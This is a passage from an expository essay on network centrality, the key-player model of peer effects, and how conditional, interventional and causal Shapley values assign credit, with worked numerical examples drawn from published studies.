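The formula works because total activity is the sum of all discounted walks in the network, and removing i eliminates the walks that visit i. Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2025), in *Influence and Connectivity in Networks*, count those walks by splitting each one at its first visit to i. The second part can be any walk that starts at i, and these add up to b(i). The first part reaches i only at its end. Following each first part with every possible walk from i back to i gives all the walks that end at i, which also add up to b(i) when edges run both ways. The walks from i back to i add up to m(i, i), so the first parts must add up to b(i)/m(i, i). Multiplying the sums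 for the first and second parts gives the intercentrality. For C, the first parts are the walk of length zero and the single steps from A and B, which add up to 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. The second parts add up to 4, so C's intercentrality is 2 × 4 = 8.

A person's intercentrality is their leave-one-out effect when v(S) is the total activity of the group S with everyone else removed. The three people's effects add up to 20, twice the actual total activity, because people who encourage one another are more active together than apart. Their Shapley values are 4, 3 and 3, each half the effect of removing that person.

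### The most active person may not be the key player

Ballester and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 11 people. Person 1 links two groups of five and knows two people in each. Within each group, everyone knows everyone else. Person 2 is one of person 1's four contacts, and person 3 knows only the other members of their own group.

| | Activity, δ = 0.1 | Fall if removed | Activity, δ = 0.2 | Fall if removed |
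|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| Person 2 | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| Person 3 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

Person 2 is more active than person 1 at both values of δ, and is the key player when δ is 0.1. When δ is 0.2, the key player is person 1, because longer walks count for more and many of them cross between the groups. Targeting person 2 would still achieve 97% of the largest possible fall.

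Choosing two people to remove is harder than choosing one. When δ is 0.2, the best pair is person 2 and person 7, one of person 1's contacts in the other group. Choosing one person at a time would instead select persons 1 and 2. Removing the best pair would reduce total activity from about 92 to 24, while removing persons 1 and 2 would reduce it only to 35. Once person 1 is gone, the groups are separate, so a second removal affects only one of them.

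### What the prediction depends on

The formula needs the right value of δ and the right network. On the line, removing C lowers the total by 8 if δ is 0.5, but by 4.8 if δ is 0.4 and by 17.3 if δ is 0.6. If a researcher missed the edge between B and C, the formula with δ at 0.5 would predict a fall of 3 from removing either A or C, and C would no longer seem to be the key player.

The remaining people must not form new ties either. If A and B began working together after C left, each would choose 2, and the total would be 4, the same as after removing A. Sun and colleagues (2021) explicitly rule out such changes, but economists often assume that people choose their ties. In one common definition of a stable network, described in *Networks* (Jackson, Rogers and Zenou, 2016), no two people without a tie would both gain from forming one. Removing someone may make a stable network unstable.

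Finally, people must respond in proportion to their neighbours' activity. Ballester and colleagues note that Katz-Bonacich centrality still approximates the equilibrium when responses are smooth but not linear. The approximation is most accurate for small changes, and removing a person can be a large change.

In the full model, each person's activity also discourages everyone else's, as when burglars compete for the same houses. Intercentrality still identifies the key player, but it no longer equals the fall in total activity when a player is removed. Suppose each unit of total activity on the line lowers everyone's best choice by 0.1. The total is then 5 instead of 10, and removing C lowers it by 3.3 instead of 8.

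### Thresholds

Some choices are all or nothing, such as whether to join a protest. Suppose Q, R and S are all friends with one another, and P's only friend is Q. P will protest regardless, and each of the others will join once one friend has. P protests first, then Q joins, and then R and S do.

| Removed beforehand | Protesters left | Fall in activity in the linear model, δ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
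| P | 0 | 2.4 |
| Q | 1 | 4.8 |
| R or S | 3 | 3.9 |

P has the fewest friends and the lowest intercentrality, but without P the protest never starts. If P instead goes home after all four have come out, Q, R and S keep one another going, and the protest loses only P.

*Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2024) finds a similar reversal even when people coordinate well enough to sustain the largest possible group. In its example, person E has the highest intercentrality, more than 50% above D's and more than double B's. But the key players are B and D, because removing either leaves only one person active. Effects weaken as they spread in the linear model, whereas with thresholds they either stop or continue at full strength. In one version of the example, weakening a tie from 2 to 1 changes nothing, but weakening it further to 0.98 makes three people inactive.

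A person who looks peripheral in the network could be the most or the least important person to remove, depending on how people respond. Choosing a key player therefore requires knowing those responses as well as who is connected to whom.

### Why records may not reveal the peer effect

Even if responses are linear, someone has to estimate δ, usually from a survey. Suppose a pupil's delinquency rises by 1 for each evening a week the pupil spends unsupervised. The rest of the class could matter in either of two ways:

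Behaviour matters: delinquency = own evenings + ½ × class average delinquency

Circumstances matter: delinquency = own evenings + class average evenings

In the second case, classmates' empty homes give pupils somewhere to meet, but their behaviour has no influence. Averaging the first equation over the class shows that half the average delinquency equals the average number of evenings, so the two equations predict the same delinquency for every pupil. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in 1993. But counselling that directly lowers one pupil's delinquency by 1 lowers the class total by 2 if classmates' behaviour has an influence, and by 1 if only their circumstances do.

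Friends may also behave alike because similar people tend to become friends (homophily). Suppose that half the pupils are thrill-seekers, and that 60% of thrill-seekers and 10% of other pupils smoke. Each pupil has one close friend, who is of the same type 80% of the time. Then 46% of pupils whose friend smokes also smoke, compared with 29% of pupils whose friend doesn't, even though nobody influences anybody. Thrill-seeking is a confounder here, like task difficulty in the earlier example of M.

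Checking who started first does not solve the problem. Thrill-seekers may also be more likely to take up smoking later, so a friend's smoking this year would predict a pupil's smoking next year without causing it. Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas argued in 2011 that observational studies generally cannot separate influence from this kind of similarity when the trait behind it is unmeasured. In *Causal inference for social network data*, Ogburn, Sofrygin and colleagues (2017) list them among the critics of well-known studies in which Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used standard regression methods to look for peer effects.

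Ogburn and colleagues also doubt models that relate friends' behaviour at a single point in time, because such models describe an equilibrium and few real processes settle into one. The objection also applies to the key-player model, since its formula compares the equilibria before and after someone is removed.

### Friends of friends and random seeds

Networks can help with the reflection problem because friends of friends are often strangers, whereas the members of a class all affect one another. On the line, suppose a change in B's circumstances would make B 1 unit more active if B were alone. With δ = 1/2, B's equilibrium activity rises by 1.5, C's by 1 and A's by 0.5. A has no tie to B and responds only to C, so dividing A's rise by C's gives the peer effect, 0.5. Economists call B's circumstances an instrument for C's behaviour.

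This requires that B's circumstances affect A only through C's behaviour, and that enough people have friends of friends who are not their own friends. *Who is the Key Player?* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2020) stresses a further condition, that unmeasured traits must not affect both whom people befriend and how they behave. If thrill-seekers befriend one another, for example, the characteristics of a pupil's friends of friends may be correlated with the pupil's own taste for risk.

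Randomised seeding avoids this problem by choosing at random who first receives some information or treatment. Researchers can then compare people whose friends received it with people whose friends did not. They should record the network beforehand, because the treatment might change who is friends with whom. They also need to compare people with the same number of friends. If 10% of people receive the treatment, someone with one friend has a 10% chance of having a treated friend, while someone with ten has a 65% chance.

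Randomly selecting who is treated lets researchers estimate the effect of a friend's treatment, which may differ from the effect of the friend's behaviour. If C receives a leaflet about quitting smoking and passes it to A, A may quit even if C does not. To estimate δ from such an experiment, researchers have to assume that C's treatment affects A only by changing C's behaviour.

### Looking for the key player in a school

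Lee and colleagues applied the model to delinquency among 173 students at one American school, using a survey from 1994–95. They chose the school because its records were unusually complete. Students could name up to five male and five female friends, and named 5.57 on average. They measured delinquency by how often a student did things such as smoking, getting drunk, lying to parents and skipping school, on a scale from 0 (never) to 6 (nearly every day). The average score was 1.30.

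Using friends of friends as instruments gave a peer effect of −0.0269, with a standard error of 0.0262, which is no evidence of influence. Lee and colleagues suspected that unmeasured traits were affecting friendships, so they replaced students' actual friends with the friends predicted from grade, age, gender and race. These predictions were too weak to give a precise estimate on their own, so Lee and colleagues also assumed that the unexplained parts of different students' delinquency are unrelated. This could be false if, for example, students in the same grade share a bad teacher.

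The new estimate was 0.0855 with a standard error of 0.0429, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.17, which is a wide range for a policy to depend on. If every student had exactly 5.57 friends, directly lowering one student's delinquency by 1 would lower the school's total by 1.9 at the central estimate, by 1.0 at the bottom of the interval, and by 18 at the top.

They also modelled how friendships form, so they could drop the assumption that no new ties form. They removed each student in turn from the simulated network, let the others change friends, and calculated the new total. They repeated this 1,000 times per student.

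| Student removed | Fall in total delinquency |
|---|---|
| Key player | 7.41% |
| Key player according to the friends-of-friends estimate | 4.36% |
| Most delinquent student | 1.48% |
| Random student, on average | 1.30% |

The ranking was similar whether or not students could change friends (the correlation was 0.92). The estimation method mattered more, since the rankings from the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.38.

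The advantage over removing the most delinquent student may be partly due to how Lee and colleagues calculated the totals. They counted only the delinquency that the model predicts from students' characteristics and friendships, so a student who is far more delinquent than predicted is undercounted. For example, a student with a score of 4 would account for 1.8% of the school's delinquency without influencing anyone, already more than 1.48%. Using predicted delinquency may also help explain why the key-player ranking had almost no correlation (0.04) with students' actual delinquency.

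The study shows what the fitted model predicts would happen if a student were removed, but it doesn't test those predictions, because no student left the school. A test would compare them with what happened after real departures, preferably ones unrelated to the students' behaviour.

### Regressions on centrality

A more common approach is to regress an outcome on a centrality score without using the model. For example, researchers have asked whether better-connected venture capital firms have more successful investments. The slope measures how the outcome differs between more and less central members, which may differ from the effect of changing someone's position or removing them. This is so even if the key-player model is exactly true. Activity then equals Katz-Bonacich centrality, so regressing one on the other gives a slope of 1. On the line, that regression would correctly predict activities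 of 4 and 3, but removing those members would reduce total activity by 8 and 6.

Errors in the network distort the slope as well. Cai (2026), in *Linear Regression with Centrality Measures*, studies cases in which the outcome depends on how likely each pair is to interact, but researchers see only which pairs did. In a village, they might record who lent money to whom last year and use it to represent who would lend to whom in an emergency. For degree, with no other variables in the regression, chance variation in the records shrinks the slope towards zero:

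estimated slope ≈ true slope × (variance of true degree) / (variance of true degree + variance of error)

Suppose half the villagers can expect 15 lending partners in a year and the other half 5, so the variance of true degree is 25. If each loan is unlikely and independent of the others, the variance of the error is about equal to the average degree, 10. The estimated slope is then 25/35, or 71%, of the true slope. If the records covered only a tenth of a year, the expected numbers would be 1.5 and 0.5, and the estimate would be 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the true slope. For measures that use longer walks, controlling for other variables can bias the estimate in either direction.

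In Cai's simulations with 1,000 people and an average degree of 20, 95% confidence intervals for the slope on degree contained the true value only 50% of the time. With an average degree of about 5, they essentially never did. Cai's corrections raise coverage to 94% and 90%, respectively. If the true slope is zero, there is nothing to shrink, so the usual test for an association remains valid as long as the network is not too sparse. Cai does not cover Katz-Bonacich centrality, which is hard to analyse in sparse networks.

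Eigenvector centrality needs a denser network than degree does. In a very sparse network, a few people with many recorded ties can dominate the scores, which then contain little information about the rest of the network. The measure that predicts best may therefore be misleading evidence of how influence travels. Cai gives an example from Nyakatoke, a Tanzanian village of 119 households, where well-connected households might have steadier spending on food because others help them through hard times. In a network of ties that both households had reported, with an average degree of 2.3, degree was associated with steadier spending (p = 0.013) but eigenvector centrality was not (p = 0.41). This difference may be due only to the sparse data, so it doesn't establish that only direct ties matter. In a denser network of loans, with an average degree of 16.5, the two measures had similar slopes (−0.023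 and −0.019).

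## When is a Shapley value a causal quantity?

A Shapley value is an average of differences in v, so it measures an effect only if those differences are effects. Researchers who work from records usually define v(S) as the expected outcome, E[Y], given what the members of S did on some occasion. There are two ways to do this:

Conditional: v(S) = E[Y | S acted this way]

Interventional: v(S) = E[Y | do(S acts this way)]

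Conditional Shapley values use a conditional v(S), the average outcome in the recorded cases where the members of S happened to act this way. Do-Shapley values use an interventional v(S), the average outcome if somebody made them act this way. According to *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025), Yonghan Jung and colleagues introduced do-Shapley values in 2022.

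The two definitions give different values for M, who works mostly on easy tasks but has no effect on success. The conditional definition assigns M's presence 36 percentage points, the difference between success rates of 78% with M and 42% without, while the interventional definition assigns it zero.

Leaving a member out of S usually means that its behaviour is unspecified, not that it is absent. The value of the empty coalition is then the overall success rate, 60%. M's conditional Shapley value is 18 points on tasks M worked on and −18 points on the others, the same 36-point gap. M's do-Shapley value is zero on both kinds of task.

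Recording the confounder does not fully solve the problem. Suppose we add task difficulty as a second player and consider an easy task that M worked on.

| What v takes as given | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60% | 60% |
| M works | 78% | 60% |
| the task is easy | 90% | 90% |
| both | 90% | 90% |
| **Shapley value of M** | 9 points | 0 points |
| **Shapley value of difficulty** | 21 points | 30 points |

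Once we know the task is easy, learning that M worked on it adds nothing. But the Shapley value also counts the order in which M comes first. In that order, M adds 18 points because M's presence suggests that the task is easy. The earlier comparison of tasks of the same difficulty correctly gave zero because it left out this order.

### Explaining a model's predictions

In machine learning, the players are usually the inputs of a predictive model, and the Shapley values divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so calculating v(S) requires a rule for filling in the inputs outside S. One rule is to average the predictions over the records that match the case being explained on every input in S, which gives conditional Shapley values. Another is to overwrite the inputs in S with the case's values in every record, then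 average the predictions. The results are called marginal or interventional Shapley values.

In general, the two rules agree only if the inputs are independent. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in methods based on Shapley values.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined v with the conditional rule but approximated it by overwriting. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) developed better ways to calculate the conditional version. They argue that v(S) should resemble a prediction made from only the inputs in S, and that the conditional average is the prediction of this kind with the smallest mean squared error. They warn that treating dependent inputs as independent can give very wrong explanations,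 even for a simple linear model.

Later that year, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that overwriting was the right rule and that such improvements made SHAP worse. In their example, a model has two inputs, which are both 1 half the time and both 0 otherwise. The model copies the first input and ignores the second. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. The conditional values are 0.25 each, because learning either input reveals the output. With overwriting, the first input gets 0.5 and the second gets 0.

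The conditional result does not violate the null player axiom, even though the second input does nothing. The axiom concerns what an input adds to v, and the second input does add something to the conditional v when it comes first. The axioms therefore do not determine which v to use.

Janzing and colleagues justify overwriting with a causal argument. A model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the things they describe are related in the world. Someone filling in a form can change one answer and leave the others alone, and overwriting gives the average prediction after such a change. Interventional values are therefore averages of real effects on the model's output, and calculating them doesn't require a causal graph of the world.

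Rozenfeld (2024) agrees in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*. With two correlated inputs, the conditional values are the average of two causal analyses, one in which the first input causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional rule treats correlation as causation.

Overwriting has a drawback too, because it can create impossible cases, such as a person under 16 with a driving licence. A model has no training data for such people, so its predictions about them may be arbitrary. Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem that better data or models can partly solve. Until they do, an interventional value may depend heavily on predictions the model will never have to make.

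Other researchers have proposed choosing by purpose, using interventional values to be "true to the model" and conditional values to be "true to the data". Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and the men in its records earn more than the women. The interventional value of gender is zero, which is useful to an applicant asking whether ticking a different box would have changed the decision. The conditional value is not zero, which is useful to a regulator asking whether men and women tend to get different predictions. Conditional values also help in deciding what information to collect, since they reflect how much the best forecast changes once an input is known.

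### Effects on the model and effects in the world

An input can affect a model's prediction even if the thing it describes has no effect on the outcome. Suppose nobody recorded how difficult M's tasks were, and a model predicts success from M's attendance alone. Changing that input from absent to present raises the prediction by 36 points, so M's interventional value on a task M worked on is 18 points. But sending M to more tasks would not make more of them succeed. If the model also had difficulty as an input, its predictions might not depend on M's attendance, and M's interventional value would then be zero.

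A model with all the right inputs can still give misleading Shapley values, because overwriting an input leaves the others as they were. Parafita and colleagues give the example of a salary that depends on age, education and seniority, where education also affects seniority. Overwriting education leaves out the promotions that a degree brings. Conditioning on education includes them, but it also changes the expected age, which a degree doesn't affect. A do-Shapley value includes education's effect on seniority without changing age.

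Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the same idea to explain a model's predictions. Their causal Shapley values define v(S) as the average prediction after an intervention in the world, which can also change the other inputs. They tested this on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Overwriting gave almost the same explanation for both days, based mainly on temperature. Causal Shapley values explained the two days differently because they accounted for the effect of season on temperature, and 13 °C is cool for October but warm for December.

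These are still explanations of a model. They explain why people rented bicycles only if the model is right about how rentals respond to season and weather. A do-Shapley value avoids this requirement by using the outcome itself in v, but the researcher then has to estimate how the outcome responds to interventions.

### Breakfast and diabetes

Many models predict a cause from its effects, as when a doctor infers a disease from a blood test. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that conditional Shapley values can then give credit to something unrelated to the outcome. In their example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and some patients ignore an instruction to skip breakfast before a glucose test. The reading follows the equation

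glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

Carbohydrates at breakfast average 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. What patients eat is unrelated to whether they have diabetes. For a patient whose reading is 130, the equation implies the following:

| Carbohydrates | Chance of diabetes | Conditional Shapley value of breakfast |
|---|---|---|
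| 20 | 99% | +41 points |
| 60 | 21% | +2 points |
| 100 | less than 0.1% | −9 points |

A large breakfast explains a high reading, so the doctor no longer needs diabetes to explain it. In the earlier example of brain regions, controlling for region 2 made its two causes correlated in the same way. The doctor is right to take breakfast into account, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

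Do-Shapley values avoid this mistake by giving zero to both breakfast and glucose, since neither causes diabetes in the example. That is correct as a statement about causes but useless to someone who wants to know which measurements help with diagnosis. Martin and Haufe therefore propose cc-Shapley values, short for "causal context". Each marginal contribution compares what we expect with and without observing one variable, while an intervention sets the variables already in the coalition:

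E[Y | we observe j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

If somebody set a patient's glucose to 130 directly, the reading would no longer be evidence of diabetes, and knowing what the patient ate for breakfast wouldn't change that. Breakfast therefore gets zero whether or not glucose is in the coalition. With carbohydrates at 20 and a reading of 130, glucose gets 44 points. The chance of diabetes is 84 points above the average, so the cc-Shapley values fall short of the total by 41 points, the amount the conditional values gave to breakfast.

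The cc-Shapley method also corrects the sign of a score in another simulated example. There, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but its conditional Shapley values suggest that it lowers the risk when glucose and average blood sugar are also in the model.

However, cc-Shapley values are not effects, because they keep the associations that confounders create. M would still get 9 points on the easy task, the same as M's conditional value. They also require a known causal graph with no hidden common causes, which Martin and Haufe acknowledge is usually hard to obtain.

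### A manager and a worker

Even with a correct causal graph, there is more than one way to divide credit along a chain. Suppose a manager orders an action on half of all days, and the worker acts exactly when ordered to. The outcome is 1 if the worker acts and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. On a day when the manager gives the order, the outcome is 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and that difference is the credit to divide.

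| Rule | v(manager) | v(worker) | Manager's credit | Worker's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effects | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Do-Shapley | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under all three rules, the empty coalition has a value of 0.5 and the manager and worker together have a value of 1.

The direct-effects rule is the same as overwriting the inputs of a model that predicts the outcome. Setting the order leaves the worker acting on half of all days, so the manager adds nothing. This rule counts only influence that doesn't pass through another member. It would suit someone looking for the step that produced the outcome, but it gives no credit to anyone who works entirely through others.

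The do-Shapley rule counts the total effect of setting each member's behaviour. Making the manager give the order guarantees an outcome of 1, and so does making the worker act. Whoever joins first therefore adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so the symmetry axiom requires equal credit.

In 2019, Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which drop the symmetry requirement and use only the orders of arrival in which causes come before their effects. Here the manager always comes first and gets all the credit. Heskes and colleagues mention psychological theories that would favour this rule. According to these theories, when events follow one another in time, people tend to give most of the credit or blame to the root cause.

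The three rules divide the same 0.5 and are consistent with the same causal facts in the example. If the manager had withheld the order, or the worker had ignored it, the outcome would have been 0. Whether to give each person 0.25 or the manager all 0.5 is therefore a decision about how to share credit for an effect that passes through both people, and no experiment could settle it.

Experiments can show whether there is a chain. Suppose the worker is responding to a siren rather than to the manager, and the manager shouts the order whenever the siren sounds. The records would look the same as they would with a chain, so the conditional Shapley values would still be 0.25 each. But making the manager shout without the siren would not affect the worker, so the do-Shapley values would be 0 for the manager and 0.5 for the worker.

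Asymmetric values depend on the assumed causal order even when one member has no influence on the other. Heskes and colleagues consider two independent switches, each on half the time, and an output that is 1 when exactly one of them is on. When the output is 1, each switch has a Shapley value of 0.25. If we assume the first switch comes before the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 0.5, although the switches haven't changed. The first switch gets 0 because knowing its position alone doesn't change the expected output.

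Do-Shapley values have a different weakness. They depend on how finely we divide a chain. If we add a secretary who passes the manager's order on to the worker without changing it, any of the three could guarantee the outcome, so each gets 1/6, and the manager's credit falls from 0.25 to about 0.17.

### What each member adds of its own

In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) propose a measure that assigns no contribution to such a secretary. In their example, a delay to train A delays train B, which then delays train C. They ask how C would have done if B had added no delay beyond what it inherited from A, rather than how much earlier C would have arrived if B had been on time.

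The same distinction applies to three authors who write one section each and pass the document along. The last author could have changed every section and so had the most influence in the sense of do, but contributed only one section. Janzing and colleagues also mention the driver of a bank's money transporter, who could affect the bank's revenue by stealing the money. A discussion of what influences revenue would normally leave the driver out unless there were a significant chance of such a theft.

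To calculate the measure, one writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term for whatever that member adds independently. Substituting these equations into one another expresses the outcome in terms of the noise alone. A coalition's value is how much knowing its members' noise terms reduces uncertainty about the outcome (measured by variance, for example). The Shapley value of each noise term is that member's intrinsic causal contribution.

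The manager's orders are unpredictable, so they count as the manager's own noise. The outcome is 0 or 1 equally often, so its variance is 0.25. This measure assigns all of that variance to the manager and none to a worker who always obeys. Adding a secretary who repeats the orders does not change the manager's contribution. The asymmetric rule also gave the manager everything, but it divided the result of a single day, whereas this measure divides the variation across days.

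The contributions are causal in an unusual sense. Janzing and colleagues consider interventions that keep the worker's usual response to orders and change only the worker's own part, whereas an ordinary intervention would replace that response with a fixed action. In their kind of intervention, if the worker does the opposite of the order 10% of the time, an experimenter would let the worker hear the real order but decide at random whether the worker follows it or does the opposite, with a 10% chance of the opposite.

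With that worker, knowing the order reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.09. Knowing only whether the worker will do the opposite does not reduce it, and knowing both removes it. The manager's contribution is (0.16 + 0.25)/2 = 0.205, and the worker's is (0 + 0.09)/2 = 0.045.

These numbers depend on details that we can't learn from records or ordinary experiments. Suppose a second worker acts regardless of orders on 10% of days, refuses to act on another 10%, and obeys on the rest. Both workers act on 90% of the days with an order and on 10% of the days without one. But the second worker's contribution is 0.07 instead of 0.045, and the manager's is 0.18. To tell the two workers apart, we would have to know what the worker would have done on the same day if the manager had done the opposite.

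### Working out the value of every coalition

Do-Shapley values require only averages under intervention, one for every coalition. Such an average is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions are enough to determine it. An experiment could determine each coalition's value directly, but it would need a separate condition for each coalition. A researcher who has only records needs a causal graph and enough variation in what people did.

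In the records, the worker who always obeys acts on exactly the days when the manager gives an order. Because the order and the action never vary separately, the records fit equally well with a machine that responds to the worker's action and one that responds directly to the manager's voice. If the machine responds to the worker, the manager and the worker each have a do-Shapley value of 0.25, but if it responds to the manager, the manager's value is 0.5 and the worker's is 0. Parafita and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that every combination of values has some chance of occurring.

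That assumption doesn't ensure that the records contain every useful combination. In a group of 20, finding the value of a coalition of 15 directly would require days when those 15 acted as they did on the day in question while the other five varied. Years of records might contain no other day when all 15 acted that way. A statistical model can fill the gap, but the answer then depends on the model's assumptions about the missing combinations.

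Hidden common causes can make do-Shapley values impossible to identify, even with unlimited data. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) construct two systems that produce the same records but respond differently to interventions. They are like two houses where the heating always matches the cold outside, but only the heating and room temperature are recorded. In the first house, the heating warms the rooms just enough to cancel the cold, while in the second, neither heating nor cold affects the rooms. Heating and room temperature therefore appear unrelated in both sets of records. Setting the heating one unit above its average would raise the room temperature by one unit in the first house and leave it unchanged in the second, so the heating's do-Shapley value is 1 in the first house and 0 in the second.

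Until recently, researchers had to check for this problem coalition by coalition. Witter and colleagues proved that checking each variable on its own is enough. If hidden common causes prevent us from determining the value of some coalition, they also prevent it for at least one single variable. For 20 variables, this means 20 checks instead of about a million. The theorem applies when we know the graph, including where the hidden common causes are, and assume nothing about the form of the equations.

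Passing the checks means the values exist in principle, but someone still has to estimate them. Jung and colleagues' original method required a separate formula for each coalition, with its own statistical models. Parafita and colleagues instead fit one structural causal model to all the data and simulate the interventions in it. If the graph is right and the model reproduces the distribution of the data exactly, the model gives the correct answer for every identifiable coalition, even if its fitted equations differ from the real ones.

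The graph can also make many coalitions redundant. In a chain of 20 members leading to the outcome, once one member's behaviour is set, what earlier members do no longer affects the outcome. Each coalition's value therefore depends only on its member closest to the outcome, so 21 values are enough (one per member and one for the empty coalition) instead of over a million. Witter and colleagues use such redundancies to calculate do-Shapley values exactly. The number of values needed depends on the graph, and in the worst case every coalition's value is needed.

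All these methods take the graph as given, and a wrong graph can pass every check. If the worker does the opposite of the manager's order 10% of the time, the do-Shapley values on a day when the manager gives the order and the worker acts are 0.2 for the manager and 0.3 for the worker. An analyst who believed that the manager only approves what the worker has already done would draw the arrow from the worker to the manager, and would calculate 0 for the manager and 0.5 for the worker from the same records.

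## Do high-scoring members matter most when someone intervenes?

Records can fit a causal graph even if one of its arrows points the wrong way, so the most direct test of a score is to change a member and see what happens. Researchers have mostly run this test on simulated systems and artificial neural networks, where they know every cause and can repeat an intervention thousands of times.

### Networks inferred from data

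Dablander and Hinne tested their warning about central nodes by simulation. They generated causal graphs of 10 to 50 variables, from sparse to dense, in which each variable was a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. They drew 5,000 observations from each graph and inferred an undirected network from these alone, connecting two variables if they remained correlated after controlling for all the others. They ranked the variables by degree, closeness, betweenness, eigenvector centrality and strength, which is the sum of a node's edge weights, ignoring their signs.

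They compared these rankings with each variable's true influence. They measured that influence by cutting the variable's outgoing arrows, feeding random values from its usual range to the variables it directly affects, and calculating how much the joint behaviour of all the variables changed. They repeated every setting 500 times.

The average rank correlation between centrality and influence was between 0.3 and 0.5. In graphs with 30 or more variables, the correlation fell as the graphs became denser and eventually became negative. In most settings, the most central variable was the most influential one no more often than a randomly chosen variable was. With 500 runs per setting, the margin of error is a few percentage points, so any advantage must have been small. A therapist who could treat only one symptom would get little help from a ranking like this.

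The explanation is partly that the inferred network has no arrows and partly that controlling for a common effect makes its causes correlated, as in the earlier example where brain regions 1 and 3 drive region 2. Suppose region 2's activity is the sum of theirs plus noise, and all three sources of variation are equally large. The edges between region 2 and the others then have a weight of 0.71 each, and the false edge between regions 1 and 3 has a weight of −0.5. Region 2 has a strength of 1.41, compared with 1.21 for the others, and it also ranks first on eigenvector centrality. Yet changing region 2 would affect neither of the others. Region 2 would still rank first on both measures if it drove the other two, so a top-ranked region may be the most influential one or have no influence on the others.

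In a larger causal graph, variables near the start tend to have many effects and those near the end tend to have many causes. Both kinds of variable get edges from these links. Dablander and Hinne think this explains the negative correlations, because as graphs become denser, the variables at the end gain more causes and therefore higher scores, although they affect little.

Eigenvector centrality was the exception. Its correlation with influence rose steeply in large, dense graphs, and it became better at finding the most influential variable. A likely reason is that a node's score increases with its neighbours' scores, so the high scores at the end of the causal order also raise the scores of the causes. But the result depended on the weights of the arrows, which averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, making about 73% of the effects positive. When the weights averaged zero, the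 steep rise disappeared. Dablander and Hinne consider the first setting more realistic but do not hold this view strongly, so a researcher who doesn't know the typical weights cannot rely on eigenvector centrality either.

### Nudging and forcing

These causal graphs contain no feedback, but friends, neurons and symptoms may affect each other in both directions. In *Dynamic importance of network nodes is poorly predicted by static structural features* (2019), van Elteren, Quax and Sloot simulated systems with such feedback. Each node is either up or down and tends to match its neighbours, but noise sometimes makes it do the opposite. They used 16 random networks of 10 nodes each, and a 12-node network based on a survey of depressive symptoms among bereaved and married older people.

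The researchers pushed one node at a time towards pointing up, released it, and added up how far the nodes' behaviour differed from normal until the difference faded. The node with the largest total was the driver node. Some pushes were soft interventions, which add an influence to a node but leave its usual causes in place. Others were hard interventions, which fix the node's state so that its neighbours no longer affect it, as do(X = x) does in causal graphs.

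Degree, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality identified the driver node poorly under soft interventions but became predictive under hard ones. A calculation shows why the strength of the intervention matters. At one level of noise, a node with k neighbours that all point up points up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−k)). A downward intervention as strong as one neighbour's influence is equivalent to lowering k by 1.

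| Neighbours pointing up | Chance of pointing up | Chance after the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.2% |

The nudge barely moves the well-connected node, because its five neighbours hold it in place. Forcing the node down would override their influence, and the change would then affect all five. In these simulations, the best targets for a small nudge tended to have a moderate number of connections, enough to pass on a change but not so many that the nudge had no effect.

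Forcing a node can also make the system behave in ways it never does by itself. In one of the simulations, the nodes, left alone, mostly pointed the same way for a while, and then most of them flipped. Holding a single node up constantly pulled its neighbours in that direction, and they pulled their own neighbours. This stopped the flips, so the experimenter was measuring influence in a system with a permanent bias. A soft nudge did not stop the flips.

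For this reason, van Elteren and colleagues advise against hard interventions when the aim is to understand normal behaviour. But vaccinating a person, deleting a gene and dismissing an employee are hard interventions. Anyone considering one needs to know what unusual behaviour may follow, and centrality may be a better guide here than it is for a small nudge.

At medium and high noise, the symptom network's driver node was sadness under soft nudges and the feeling of being disliked under hard interventions. This is not evidence about how to treat bereaved people, because the network's edges were inferred from survey answers, with all the problems that Dablander and Hinne describe.

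Van Elteren and colleagues propose replacing centrality with integrated mutual information, which measures how much information a node's state at one moment provides about the whole system's state at another, summed over increasing time gaps. Calculating it doesn't require interventions or knowledge of the network. In nearly all of the random networks, it identified the driver node perfectly for at least one size of nudge, which centrality did not always do. This is a lenient standard because they tried several sizes, but integrated mutual information also did better in their statistical tests, except for hard interventions.

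The method assumes a closed system, meaning that the records include everything that matters. If a node's information about the future came entirely from another node, that other node would have even more. So as long as any such source is in the records, the node with the most information must have some influence of its own. In the earlier example, a manager shouts whenever a siren sounds, and the shouts predict what the worker will do. If nobody recorded the siren, the manager could appear to drive the system without affecting anyone.

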